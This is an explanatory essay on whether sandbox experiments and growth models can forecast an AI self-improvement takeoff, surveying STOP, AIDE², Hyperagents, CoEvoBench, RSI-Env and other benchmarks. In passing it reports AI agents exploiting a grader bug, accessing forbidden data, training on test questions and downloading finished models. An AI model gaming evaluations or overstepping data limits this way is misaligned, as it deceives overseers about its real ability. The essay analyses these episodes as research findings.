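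The last few percent therefore matter more than all the rest. Suppose AI does its share of the work a hundred times as fast as people do. With 90 percent of the work automated, research overall is about nine times as fast, and with 99 percent it is about 50 times as fast. On a benchmark, the step from 90 to 99 percent would look like a modest improvement. A test could also overstate the speed-up if it leaves out the vague, month-long tasks that are hardest to automate. An AI system could then get a perfect score while people still do a tenth of the real work, which limits the speed-up to a factor of ten.

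Some parts of the work also have little room to improve, like the half-efficient chip code mentioned earlier, while other algorithms have improved by many powers of ten. Experimenters tend to choose tasks where a computer can check the result quickly. These are often optimization problems that could reach such a limit, and they are also the tasks where Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most. So a small test may find strong feedback in the part of the work where it will end soonest. This bias would shrink if experimenters tried several kinds of improvement and reported how far each remained from its best possible value.

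Another difficulty is that the loop requires only that AI get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate this narrow ability from the broad abilities needed for most other work. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while the rest of the economy barely changed. This might happen if scaling were enough to make AI superhuman at optimization but progress elsewhere depended on scarce data. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and that it could extend to mathematics and software engineering, where results are easy to check.

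An experiment on training code would measure the narrow loop and could miss a takeoff's effects on everything else. Treating narrow and broad progress as separate could also be a mistake. A narrow system might discover, say, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples and to keep updating their weights while in use. That could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress, and no one could have predicted the change from the earlier data.

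A spurt of growth can still do harm even if it doesn't last, because ten doublings are a thousandfold gain. Thorstad's own example of growth that did not last is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the accelerating trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. That prediction was badly wrong, but the population still grew enormously before it began to level off.

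### Loops that run outside the sandbox

An experiment on a single AI system also leaves out feedback that runs through other people's money and research. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include the loop from revenue to chips to better models. They first rewrite the condition for software alone, which is that the strength of the loop through ability, divided by one minus the direct effect, has to be above 1. In the earlier example that is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, so the software loop fizzles.

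They then add one term for revenue that buys training compute and data, which raise ability directly, and another for revenue that buys compute for research, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. If these came to 0.16 and 0.08, the total would be 1.04, and the system as a whole would accelerate even though its software loop could not do so alone. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a perfectly accurate sandbox test could give the wrong answer. The loop through training compute needs no progress in algorithms, so no test of algorithmic self-improvement could detect it.

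The economic loops are also slower, because companies have to build data centers and chip factories. A takeoff that depended on them would probably take years, so omitting them matters less to someone who only wants to rule out a takeoff of months. The omission matters more if AI companies can raise money before they have the revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, more than customers, now finance these companies, so an impressive model could bring in money for chips well before it produced revenue.

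Improvements also spread between organizations through publications, shared software, people who change jobs, and models that competitors can use. Burtsev extends his model to a network of research groups and finds that the network can amplify gains even when no single member does so alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two similar companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Gains at either company alone would die out, but across both companies each unit leads to 1.1 units in the next cycle, so the gains grow.

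Burtsev simulates three such networks, each with three members:

| Network | Research effort | Years from human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 4.5 |

The open network makes this last step fastest, although it has the least research effort and none of its members could sustain the process alone. The competing blocs reach human-level AI first, after about nine years. Burtsev chose the numbers to show how the mechanism works, not to forecast. He assumed strong exchange in the open network, and nobody has measured how strong exchange is between real companies. But his result means that even a company that tested its own full-sized research process, with its own chips and staff, could correctly find that it can't sustain acceleration alone while belonging to a network that can.

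### Forecasts from the software loop

Davidson has built the best-known forecasts of this kind. His 2023 model produced the steep but continuous path described earlier. It covers both compute and software, and includes research on better chips, rising spending and the gradual automation of research. His later work with Eth isolates software by holding the stock of chips fixed.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses the software model to make a forecast. The forecast starts when a company has automated its research to the degree described earlier, with 900 times the original amount of thinking. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would then fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that ten years of progress would. The chances of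 fitting the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40 and 10 percent. They count progress from both chips and software and assume that software supplied half of recent progress, so three years of progress in one year means six years of software progress.

The forecast comes from many simulations that draw four numbers at random from ranges the authors chose:

- Full automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a middle value of 8.
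- The returns to research, r, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.
- Software can improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten before it reaches a ceiling.
- Doubling the number of researchers working in parallel multiplies the pace by 2 raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.6.

Small tests mainly provide evidence about r, and even r is hard to measure precisely enough. The paper's middle values correspond to an E of about 1.05, at which one doubling of software speeds up growth by only about 3.5 percent. A short experiment could not detect so small a change. In the simulations, r also falls steadily as software approaches its ceiling. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance, and progress then slows.

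The other inputs are harder to test. The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five researchers, whose guesses ranged from 2 to 20 times for AI progress as a whole, and partly from a formula in which AI labor can partly make up for a fixed supply of chips. In that formula, 900 times as much thinking makes research about 15 times as fast. If each unit of labor instead needed its own share of chips, as each bicycle needs a rider, the extra thinking would speed up research far less.

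To estimate the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden compared a human's lifetime of learning, which they put at 10²⁴ operations, with 10²⁸ for training the first fully automated researcher. The gap allows about four powers of ten of improvement, give or take two, before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They added another four to ten powers of ten for possible improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material and brain designs that evolution could not reach. They call the uncertainty massive and do not put much faith in the specific numbers. Their forecast is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. A very large explosion needs a distant ceiling and returns that stay high until software gets close to it, a combination they consider plausible but unlikely.

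Thorstad thinks the returns will not stay high. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He cites drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He also cites semiconductor research, whose productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving only because companies spent far more. He thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them. Even a slow decline in returns would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

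Davidson and his co-authors already include this decline as β. They can accept all of Thorstad's examples and still expect an explosion, as long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Chips could not do the research that improved them, so the workforce in semiconductor research did not grow automatically. The historical cases show that β is above zero, but r depends on how large β is compared with λ, which still has to be measured for AI software.

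Thorstad's stronger point is about how far any such measurement generalizes. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, suggesting that Turing's design ability was only slightly above the average person's but led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The same objection applies to a self-improvement experiment, especially one that starts from a simple program nobody has optimized. It applies equally to an experiment that finds low returns on a program experts have improved for years. Neither experiment would measure the returns on a newly invented kind of system.

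### When small tests did predict a runaway

Even so, small experiments can sometimes predict a runaway process. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, relied on them.

In September 1941, Enrico Fermi's team at Columbia University stacked graphite blocks and 288 cans of uranium oxide into a pile 8 feet wide and 11 feet high. It was too small to sustain a chain reaction, but the team could use it to determine k, the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, leaving aside those that escape through the surface. For a reaction to sustain itself, k has to be above 1. It was 0.87. The iron cans were absorbing neutrons, so the team removed them and pressed the oxide straight into holes in the graphite, which raised k to 0.918. Purer materials helped further. In the autumn of 1942, physicists built 16 more experimental piles in Chicago, and Fermi predicted a k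 of about 1.04 for the full-sized design. (The figure of 1.0006 for the running reactor is lower because it also counts the neutrons that escaped or that the control rods absorbed.)

They also had a formula for size. A large pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, and the radius at which a sphere can sustain a reaction is roughly

critical radius = π × M / √(k − 1)

where M is a distance that describes how far neutrons travel in the material before something absorbs them. With k at 1.04, the radius is about 16 times M, and with k at 1.01 it is about 31 times M. If k is 1 or less, no pile is large enough. The 1941 tests therefore showed that more of the same material would never work, and they told the team what to improve.

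As the final pile grew, Fermi divided the square of its radius by the intensity of the neutrons inside, which gave a number that would fall nearly to zero as the pile became critical. The number was 390 at the 15th layer, 270 at the 25th and 149 at the 36th. He calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. The team stopped after the 57th, and on December 2, 1942, they pulled out the control rods and the reaction sustained itself.

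This worked because k is a property of the material. Graphite and uranium of the same purity, in the same arrangement, behave the same way in a small pile as in a large one, and the formula accounts for the neutrons that escape. Burtsev's reproduction number plays the role of k for AI research, but he had to choose its inputs because no data yet determine them. These inputs will probably also change as the system grows. A method that works on a small model may not help a large one, chips may become scarcer as the number of AI researchers grows, and the easy discoveries run out. Before a sandbox could work like Fermi's test piles, researchers would have to find a quantity that either stays the same as the system grows or changes by a known formula.

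## Experiments in which AI agents improve themselves

Since 2023, researchers have built loops in which an AI agent rewrites itself or another agent and then tests the result. Most of these loops change only the harness. No experiment has yet measured a number comparable to Fermi's k, but a few have begun to measure whether an improved agent is better at making the next improvement.

### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

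*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with a short program called the improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. Because the improver is also code, it can take its own code as input. Its score is then the average quality of the solutions it produces for another problem, and the highest-scoring version runs the next round.

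The main test problem was to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from labeled examples. Each label showed whether a hidden subset of the string's bits added up to an odd or an even number, and a few of the example labels were wrong. When OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the ideas, scores on fresh problems rose over the first few rounds. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, scores fell, and only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved by at least 3 percent.

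After four rounds, one GPT-4 improver also beat the original on five kinds of problem it had never worked on, though by very different amounts. The score rose from 21 to 75 percent on a standard logic problem, and from 20.6 to 22.1 on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. The loop could also exploit mistakes in the grader. An early version of the scoring code did not check the shape of the answers, so one improver reached an "accuracy" of more than 1,000 percent.

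The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to whole coding agents. A Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody knows how to find such proofs in practice, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests each change instead. An agent edits its own code and then takes a coding test. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents and does not always build on the best one, because a mediocre agent may have a good descendant. Over 80 rounds, the score on Polyglot, a coding benchmark, rose from 14 to 31 percent.

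This design assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting agents. That is plausible, because rewriting an agent is a coding task, but an agent with a high score may still produce poor descendants. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to select directly for agents that produce good descendants. It judges an agent partly by all the agents that descend from it, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

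### The two loops of AIDE²

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, uses one agent to do research and another to improve the first, which makes the difference between the two jobs easier to see. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner loop that does the research and an outer loop that rewrites the inner loop's agent.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a number to improve, such as the error of a machine-learning model. It picks one of its earlier attempts, asks a language model for a new version, runs that version and reads the score. It repeats this until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. Then it submits one solution, which the system scores on data the agent never saw.

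In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of all the research agents so far and rewrites the best one. The new research agent then runs the inner loop on every task in a fixed set. Some tasks involve training machine-learning models, some are optimization problems like those in programming contests, and some involve improving the harness of another agent. The new agent's grade is the average of its private scores. If this beats the best grade so far, the outer agent edits the new version next; otherwise it returns to the previous best.

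Because the budget is fixed, a rewrite can only earn a higher grade by using the same money better. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best on the scores the agents could see, so a loop without private data might have accepted them.

The first research agent was a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent and used Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Over eight days without human help, it proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 that Weco's production agent scored on the same tasks.

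The number of accepted rewrites says less than it seems to. If 100 agents received grades at random from one unchanging distribution, about four of those after the first would beat everything before them, purely by luck. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in this run and two and four in two further runs, an average of just over four. Better evidence comes from tests that had no influence on which rewrites the system kept:

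| Held-out test | Starting agent | Best agent at step 47 | Best agent at step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest optimization problems (ALE-Bench, performance score) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench, percentile) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research code (FML-Bench, improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2, gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

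The gains over the starting agent are real, and they extend to weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the original set, although that test has only one task. The final agent also clearly beats the production agent on the contest problems and matches it on the research code. But nearly all of the improvement came by step 47. Between steps 47 and 85, only the contest score rose by more than the measurement error.

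Most of the accepted changes were the kind an engineer might make. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring attempt, so nearly all its later attempts descended from one early idea. The final agent divides its effort among five general strategies and periodically tries a different one on its best solution. It also sends the model a short summary of earlier work instead of the full history, which made its prompts about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks by the end of a run. When the researchers replayed one accepted change, a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, they found that it had never altered which solution the agent chose.

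### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues call the eight-day run recursive self-improvement, but it does not meet the definition given earlier, because the production agent proposed all 99 rewrites and the improved agents proposed none. A takeoff needs improved agents to be better at the outer job as well. The researchers tested for this separately in what they call the ignition test.

The researchers used the best agent from step 47 as the outer agent and compared it with the production agent in the same role. Each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same research agent, which was also the one from step 47. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to conclude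 that it was faster, and they say only that it was not obviously worse.

Of these experiments, the ignition test comes closest to the takeoff question. It tests whether a gain in an agent's research ability makes the next gain come faster, which self-sustaining acceleration depends on, whereas a score on a research task shows only how good the agent is at research. The ignition test also compares two outer agents on the same job, so the easy early gains cannot explain a difference between them.

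With three runs on each side, however, only a large difference would have shown up. Suppose that runs with the same outer agent typically differ from their average by 0.01. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard error of about 0.008, four times the difference the researchers observed. To detect a true difference of 0.005 reliably, they would need about 60 runs on each side. A run of 50 steps presumably takes about four days, so all 120 or so runs would take more than a year one after another, though many could run at once.

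More runs might not help if the tasks have little room left for improvement. Both outer agents finished near 0.78, and so did the original eight-day run. Perhaps no harness can score much higher with Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks with this budget. If so, a better outer agent would only reach the same limit sooner, and it would be more useful to measure how long each agent takes to reach it.

Even a clear win would not show that E is above 1. Both outer agents started from the same research agent, so the test does not measure how much harder improvement gets as the easy changes run out. As in the growth models, progress slows if the improved agent works twice as fast but the next gain of the same size takes three times as much work.

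A conclusive version would therefore need a chain of agents, in which the best agent from one stage becomes the outer agent for the next and starts from its own level. The experimenters would record how many steps or dollars each further gain of the same size took. If these numbers kept falling over several stages, the loop would be accelerating. The experimenters would also need harder tasks, many parallel chains, and a held-out test of the final agent in each, which Srikanth and colleagues considered too expensive for their six runs. The result would still apply only to the harness, since the models in both loops stay the same.

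### Improvement skills that carry over

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer result on the same question. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed, handmade step produces each agent's instructions for what part of itself to change. A hyperagent is one program with a part that does the task and a part that rewrites agents. The second part can also rewrite itself, so the process for choosing changes is no longer fixed.

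The hyperagents first practiced predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward formula for training a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, the median score on fresh tasks had risen from 0 to 0.71 for the papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the robot. When the researchers kept the rewriting part fixed, the scores were only 0 for the papers and 0.21 for the robot.

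They then moved the hyperagents to a task none of them had seen, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. To measure only their skill at improving agents, they froze the rewriting part, let it produce 50 new agents, and recorded how much higher the best one scored than the starting agent. The median gain was 0 with the original rewriting part and 0.63 with one that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks. When they transferred each part separately, the evolved rewriting part produced a gain of 0.62 and the evolved task part a gain of 0.10.

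So practice on some tasks made the hyperagents better at improving agents for another task, and the skill was in the part of the hyperagent that makes the improvements. Among other things, the hyperagents had written code to track scores across generations, and they kept notes. According to the notes from one run, generation 55 rejected too many papers and generation 64 had a better balance. A later change overcorrected, and the agent accepted 94 percent of papers.

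The size of the effect is misleading, though. The starting agent scored 0 on the paper task simply because it did not give its answers in the required format. An agent that guessed at random in the right format would get about half of the answers right, so much of the rise to 0.71 may have come from learning the format. The starting score of 0 on the olympiad task had the same cause. An improver that knows to check the format will therefore look much better than one that does not.

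A longer run supports this more modest reading. When the hyperagents could keep rewriting every part of themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier practice reached 0.64 on the olympiad task and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Practice gave the first group a head start, but the second nearly caught up. If an early advantage in self-improvement compounded, we would expect the gap to widen, unless both groups were nearing a limit. They may have been near one, since a grader designed by people scored 0.67 on the same test. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

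### Loops that also retrain the model

All these loops leave the weights unchanged, so any improvement must come from using the same model better. In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let AI researchers change the weights too. Each researcher was a leading language model with its usual tools. It had 24 hours and four graphics chips to turn a small, raw model, with either 9 billion or 2 billion weights, into a useful agent for one of five kinds of work, which included fixing software and handling phone-company support cases. The researcher could retrain the small model, rewrite its harness, or do both.

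The results depended heavily on which model did the research. The 9-billion-weight model started with an average score of 1.1 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised it to 31.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 24.2, and three Chinese models to between 7.9 and 12.2. The version that the small model's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 37.4 with a good harness.

In 25 of the 28 runs that improved the system and passed an audit for cheating, the first step was the largest. The first version that the researcher submitted for testing typically achieved about three quarters of the total gain. New records became rarer as the runs went on. Xiao and colleagues conclude that current models can improve a system once but struggle to use what they learn from the improved system to improve it again.

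Their runs also show why changing two parts together is harder than changing one. In one run, GPT-6 Astra trained the small model on examples of successful work, and the trained model solved five more tasks out of 51 than the untrained version. Astra then improved the harness. This helped the untrained model, but the trained one had learned habits that suited the old harness, and it now solved four fewer tasks than the untrained one. Astra had to train the small model again on new examples to get it back ahead. In a loop like this, part of each round goes into repairing the damage that the last improvement did to components built around the old version.

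But the agent in CoEvoBench does not improve itself either. GPT-6 Astra stays the same throughout the 24 hours, and the small model it improves does no research. By contrast, *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave the 27-billion-weight model Qwen3.8-27B a very simple harness and up to ten rounds of three hours each to improve itself. Whenever the model produced a new version of its weights or harness that worked, that version took over the research.

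In their best example, the goal was to use knowledge more accurately. The original system correctly answered 82 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It rewrote its harness, and the new system scored 85 percent. The new system then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them, and its successor scored 88 percent. This fits the definition of recursive self-improvement used here, because a system that had improved itself then made a further improvement.

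Two increases in a single run are also weak evidence about what usually happens. The test had 500 questions, so each step amounts to about 15 more correct answers. Chance alone gives each score an error of about 1.6 points, though reusing the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. When the researchers gave the same starting system SimpleQA itself as its target, with feedback on its scores, accuracy fell from 82 to 66 percent.

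The successor also got worse at other tasks. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 65 to 53 percent, and the share of practical computer tasks it could complete fell from 12 to 6 percent, although it did better at competition mathematics. Science and practical computing probably matter more for AI research than short factual questions do. A third round might therefore have gone worse than the second, even though the score the system was trying to raise had gone up each time. The setup required a new version to run without errors before taking over, but did not require it to be better, so nothing would have prevented this.

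### Why the first step looks so large

Early gains that later shrink may mean that returns are falling, but most of these experiments would show that pattern whatever the long-run returns are, because they start from a system that someone has deliberately made bad. The small model in CoEvoBench began with a score near zero, partly because it could not follow the required format for its actions. Fixing that produces a one-time gain by letting the model use abilities it already has.

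*Hyperagents* includes a rare test of self-improvement from a good starting point. Zhang and colleagues gave their system the human-designed olympiad grader and let it work for 200 rounds. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56 to 60 percent. The same kind of loop had gained 61 points on a smaller test when it started from an agent that scored zero. A real takeoff would start from systems that thousands of people have already worked on, so the 4-point gain is probably the better guide to its early rounds.

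The choice of starting point can create a pattern of large early gains followed by smaller ones. In *The Trinity*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four rounds of harness improvement with Claude Opus 5, keeping the model's weights fixed. One agent builds simplified practice worlds, another tries to solve them, and a third turns the successes and failures into new pieces of harness. The average score on 28 benchmarks rose from 39.1 to 63.8 in the first round, but only to 73.2 over the next three. The later rounds also added much less than the first on benchmarks the system had not trained on.

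However, the improved agents also made five practice attempts at every benchmark before each evaluation and wrote notes for later use. The starting score of 39.1 is for an agent without notes. With notes, the unimproved agent scored 58.9. When all the agents compared have notes, the first round added 4.9 points and the next three added about 3 each. The returns still fall, but far more gently than when the first round's gain is measured from 39.1.

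Charts of these experiments usually show the best score so far, which introduces another bias. Such a curve can never go down, and it tends to flatten even when the quality of the attempts isn't changing, because the longer a search runs, the harder its record is to beat by luck. Xiao and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the order of the attempts within each run. In the first half of the attempts after the first version, new records were more common than in the shuffled runs, but in the second half they were not. This is stronger evidence of a real stall than the shape of the curve, but because the runs had only 24 hours and four chips, the stall may reflect the limits on time and computing power as much as the AI agents' ability.

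### What the designs hold fixed

| Experiment | What the loop changes | Does the improved system make the next change? | Main things held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Harness | Yes | Model, tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness | Yes | Model, tasks, the step that suggests changes, the choice of which agent to build on |
| Hyperagents | Harness, including the part that rewrites agents | Yes | Model, tasks, the choice of which agent to build on |
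| AIDE², main run | Harness | No | Both models, tasks, outer agent |
| AIDE², ignition test | Harness | On one side, an agent improved earlier makes all the changes | Both models, tasks, outer agent within each run |
| CoEvoBench | Weights and harness of a small model | No | The AI researcher, tasks, budget |
| RSI-Env (self-improving runs) | Weights and harness | Yes | Training service, overall goal, budget |
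| The Trinity | Harness | Partly: the improved world-builder makes the next practice worlds | Model, list of abilities to train |

Only RSI-Env both changes the weights and lets the improved system continue making changes, and its best example is one new harness followed by one new set of weights. In the other experiments where an improved agent makes further changes, the model stays the same. This matters because a harness, like the half-efficient chip code mentioned earlier, may have a limit of its own. Gains from rewriting it would shrink near that limit even if a loop that also trained better models were speeding up.

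Test scores make acceleration hard to see in other ways. The SimpleQA scores in RSI-Env rose by 3 points twice in a row, which looks like steady progress, while the share of mistakes removed rose from a sixth to a fifth, which looks like slight acceleration. Both readings are valid, because a percentage on a test does not correspond to any fixed amount of ability. The problem gets worse near the top of a scale, where even a huge improvement can add only the few points that remain.

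Experimenters could avoid this by measuring cost. If an improved agent reaches the old agent's final score for half the money, its efficiency has doubled, whatever the scale of the test. Researchers can then enter the result directly into a growth model as a change in A. The ignition test's comparison of 20 steps with 40 is this kind of measurement, and with enough runs to make it reliable, it would be more informative than the final grades.

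Differences between runs also make any trend hard to see. In CoEvoBench, GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at the phone-support task, and the resulting agents scored 37, 96 and 88 percent. When Xiao and colleagues tested the same finished agent several times on three of the other tasks, the scores varied by only a point or two, so the differences come from the research, not the testing. A researcher who has a good idea early gets a very different curve from one who does not. To see whether gains grow from round to round, experimenters would have to average over many runs, but most of these experiments have one to five of each kind.

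Cheating adds further uncertainty. An audit of CoEvoBench found that 22 of the 75 runs with the larger model had accessed forbidden data, and six had trained on it. Selection inflates scores even without cheating, because a researcher who tries many versions on the same tasks will keep some that scored well by luck. In one of Astra's runs, the chosen agent solved 42 of 51 tasks during development and 22 of 51 in the final test.

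Together, the experiments show that AI agents can improve the harness of an AI research agent without help, that the gains carry over to new tasks, and that within eight days they can exceed what a company's engineers achieved in two years. Agents can also get better at the work of improving agents, at least when they start out bad at it, so the feedback exists. But no experiment has shown gains that grow from one round to the next for more than a step or two. The falling gains don't show that E is below 1 either, since a weak starting point, a limited harness and a limited test would each produce them.

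### Whether stronger models would change the result

Someone who expects a fast takeoff can reply that flat curves from today's models reveal little about better ones. STOP supports this view, because scores fell when its loop ran on GPT-3.5, but the loop already worked with GPT-4. Anyone who had tried only GPT-3.5 might have given up on the idea. In CoEvoBench, GPT-6 Astra achieved more than four times the gain of Kimi K3, the weakest of the five researchers, with the same time and chips.

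The stronger models in CoEvoBench also made better decisions. On a set of command-line tasks, retraining the small model did not help either Astra or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. Astra gave up on retraining after one comparison, while Qwen attributed the failure to a lack of data, generated more, and trained again. Xiao and colleagues think the loop fails more because of poor judgment of this kind than because models can't carry out individual steps. If judgment keeps improving with each generation of models, a loop that stalls today could start to sustain itself without any change in its design.

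The opposing view is that experimenters can also study the effect of model strength. An early forum post, *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, pointed out that language models improve with compute along very regular curves. If the returns to self-improvement are equally regular, researchers can measure them on smaller, safer models and extend the curve to stronger ones. Flat results from a series of increasingly strong models would be much better evidence than a flat result from one model. The post predicted, with 65 percent confidence, that a model trained repeatedly on its own output would gain less each time.

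CoEvoBench is a small version of such a series, and it gives some support to both sides. Stronger researchers produced much larger gains, but greater strength has not yet changed the shape of the curve, since even Astra's progress came mainly in the first jump. In RSI-Env, strength did not reliably help. When Qu and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra improve the Qwen system from outside, Astra often did worse than the system did by improving itself. However, that comparison is a poor test of ability, because there was only one run of each kind and Astra stopped after 4 to 7 of its 30 hours in most of its runs, while the self-improving system used nearly all of its time.

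Some evidence also suggests that better harnesses matter less to better models. Srikanth and colleagues took the final AIDE² agent, which had evolved with Gemini 3 Flash, and ran it with two stronger models. On contest problems, the new harness helped every model, and Gemini with the new harness even outscored Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 with the old one. On machine-learning contests, Fable 5 did about as well with either harness. It may have been strong enough to do without the new harness, or its scores may have been too close to the top to show a gain. If stronger models generally benefit less from a better harness, the gains from loops that only rewrite the harness will keep flattening as models improve, and any acceleration would have to come from loops that also change the weights.

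Extending a curve fails if the returns change suddenly at some level of ability, a possibility conceded in the forum post. STOP's average results got worse with GPT-3.5 but improved with GPT-4, and the weaker models' averages showed no sign of the coming change. But three individual GPT-3.5 runs did improve, so the loop was already working some of the time. Testers who look only at averages could therefore miss the first sign that a stronger model will make the loop work reliably.

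## Tests of AI research tasks, from timed problems to open questions

All the loops in the previous section depend on how well an AI agent does research. Experimenters can also test that ability separately by giving an agent one research task and comparing its result with what people achieved. In most of these tests, the agent tries to raise a score within a time limit. A few use open questions, and agents have done much worse on those.

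### Timed benchmarks

In a timed research benchmark, an agent receives a task, a computer with a few chips and a deadline, and a program scores what it hands in. An early example, RE-Bench (2024), compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. The time limit can determine which does better, so a human score means little unless we know how long the person worked. An agent may try dozens of versions in the hour a person spends reading the code, but the person may make more progress over the following days. According to METR (2026), most benchmarks of AI research report either no human score or only one, at 8 or 40 hours.

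*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent gets a raw model with up to 4 billion weights, one chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one of seven tests, such as competition mathematics or medical advice. It starts with no code or training data. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and another language model checks for violations.

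In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Google model to write short programs. It found training examples online, filtered out those that overlapped with the test, and started training on about 200,000 of them. The training timed out after almost six hours with 38 percent of the work done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again, then trained a final time with 30,000. The Google model went from solving none of the problems to solving 37 percent, and the agent's model fees came to $4.62.

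In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 7.5 for the raw models and 51.1 for the versions their developers had trained. Progress had been quick. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, scored 9.9. But much of the gain came from a single test, calling software functions in an exact format, where Opus 4.6 raised the score from 1.5 to 75.9. On the other six tests, the models it trained did slightly worse on average than the raw models do when the prompt includes a few worked examples.

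Agents sometimes beat the developers on a narrow target. One agent trained Google's model solely to make function calls, and it scored 89 percent. Google's own version, trained for many uses, scored 67 percent. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. In the more recent CoEvoBench runs, described earlier, stronger agents with more time and more chips came closer to the developers' version, but they worked on different tasks and were allowed to rewrite the harness.

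### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million weights) to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible. Its long record of human progress provides a useful baseline for judging agents. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

METR (2026) classified the records by how original they were. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newly released software library, together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Four records are credited to an AI agent and a person. None used a deep idea, although one agent found a setting that the code had been silently ignoring for months. Recent human records looked much the same, so METR did not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. It also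 could not tell how many failed attempts came before each success, or how closely people had directed the agents.

In May 2026, agents beat the human baseline on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Entrants may change only the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and a few related settings. The AI company Prime Intellect let Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 work on the problem for two weeks, during which they did about 10,000 training runs (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

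People contributed a good deal to that record. The agents could read what human entrants posted, and Claude's winning recipe used a human method called Contra-Muon. Claude noticed this method only after the staff restarted the agent. The staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check what an agent was doing. In one round they required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

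The company then repeated the experiment on a larger scale without internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight chips. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. By then the best human entry had a claimed result of 2,600 steps.

| Model | Steps needed after one day of work | Best result | Length of best run |
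|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
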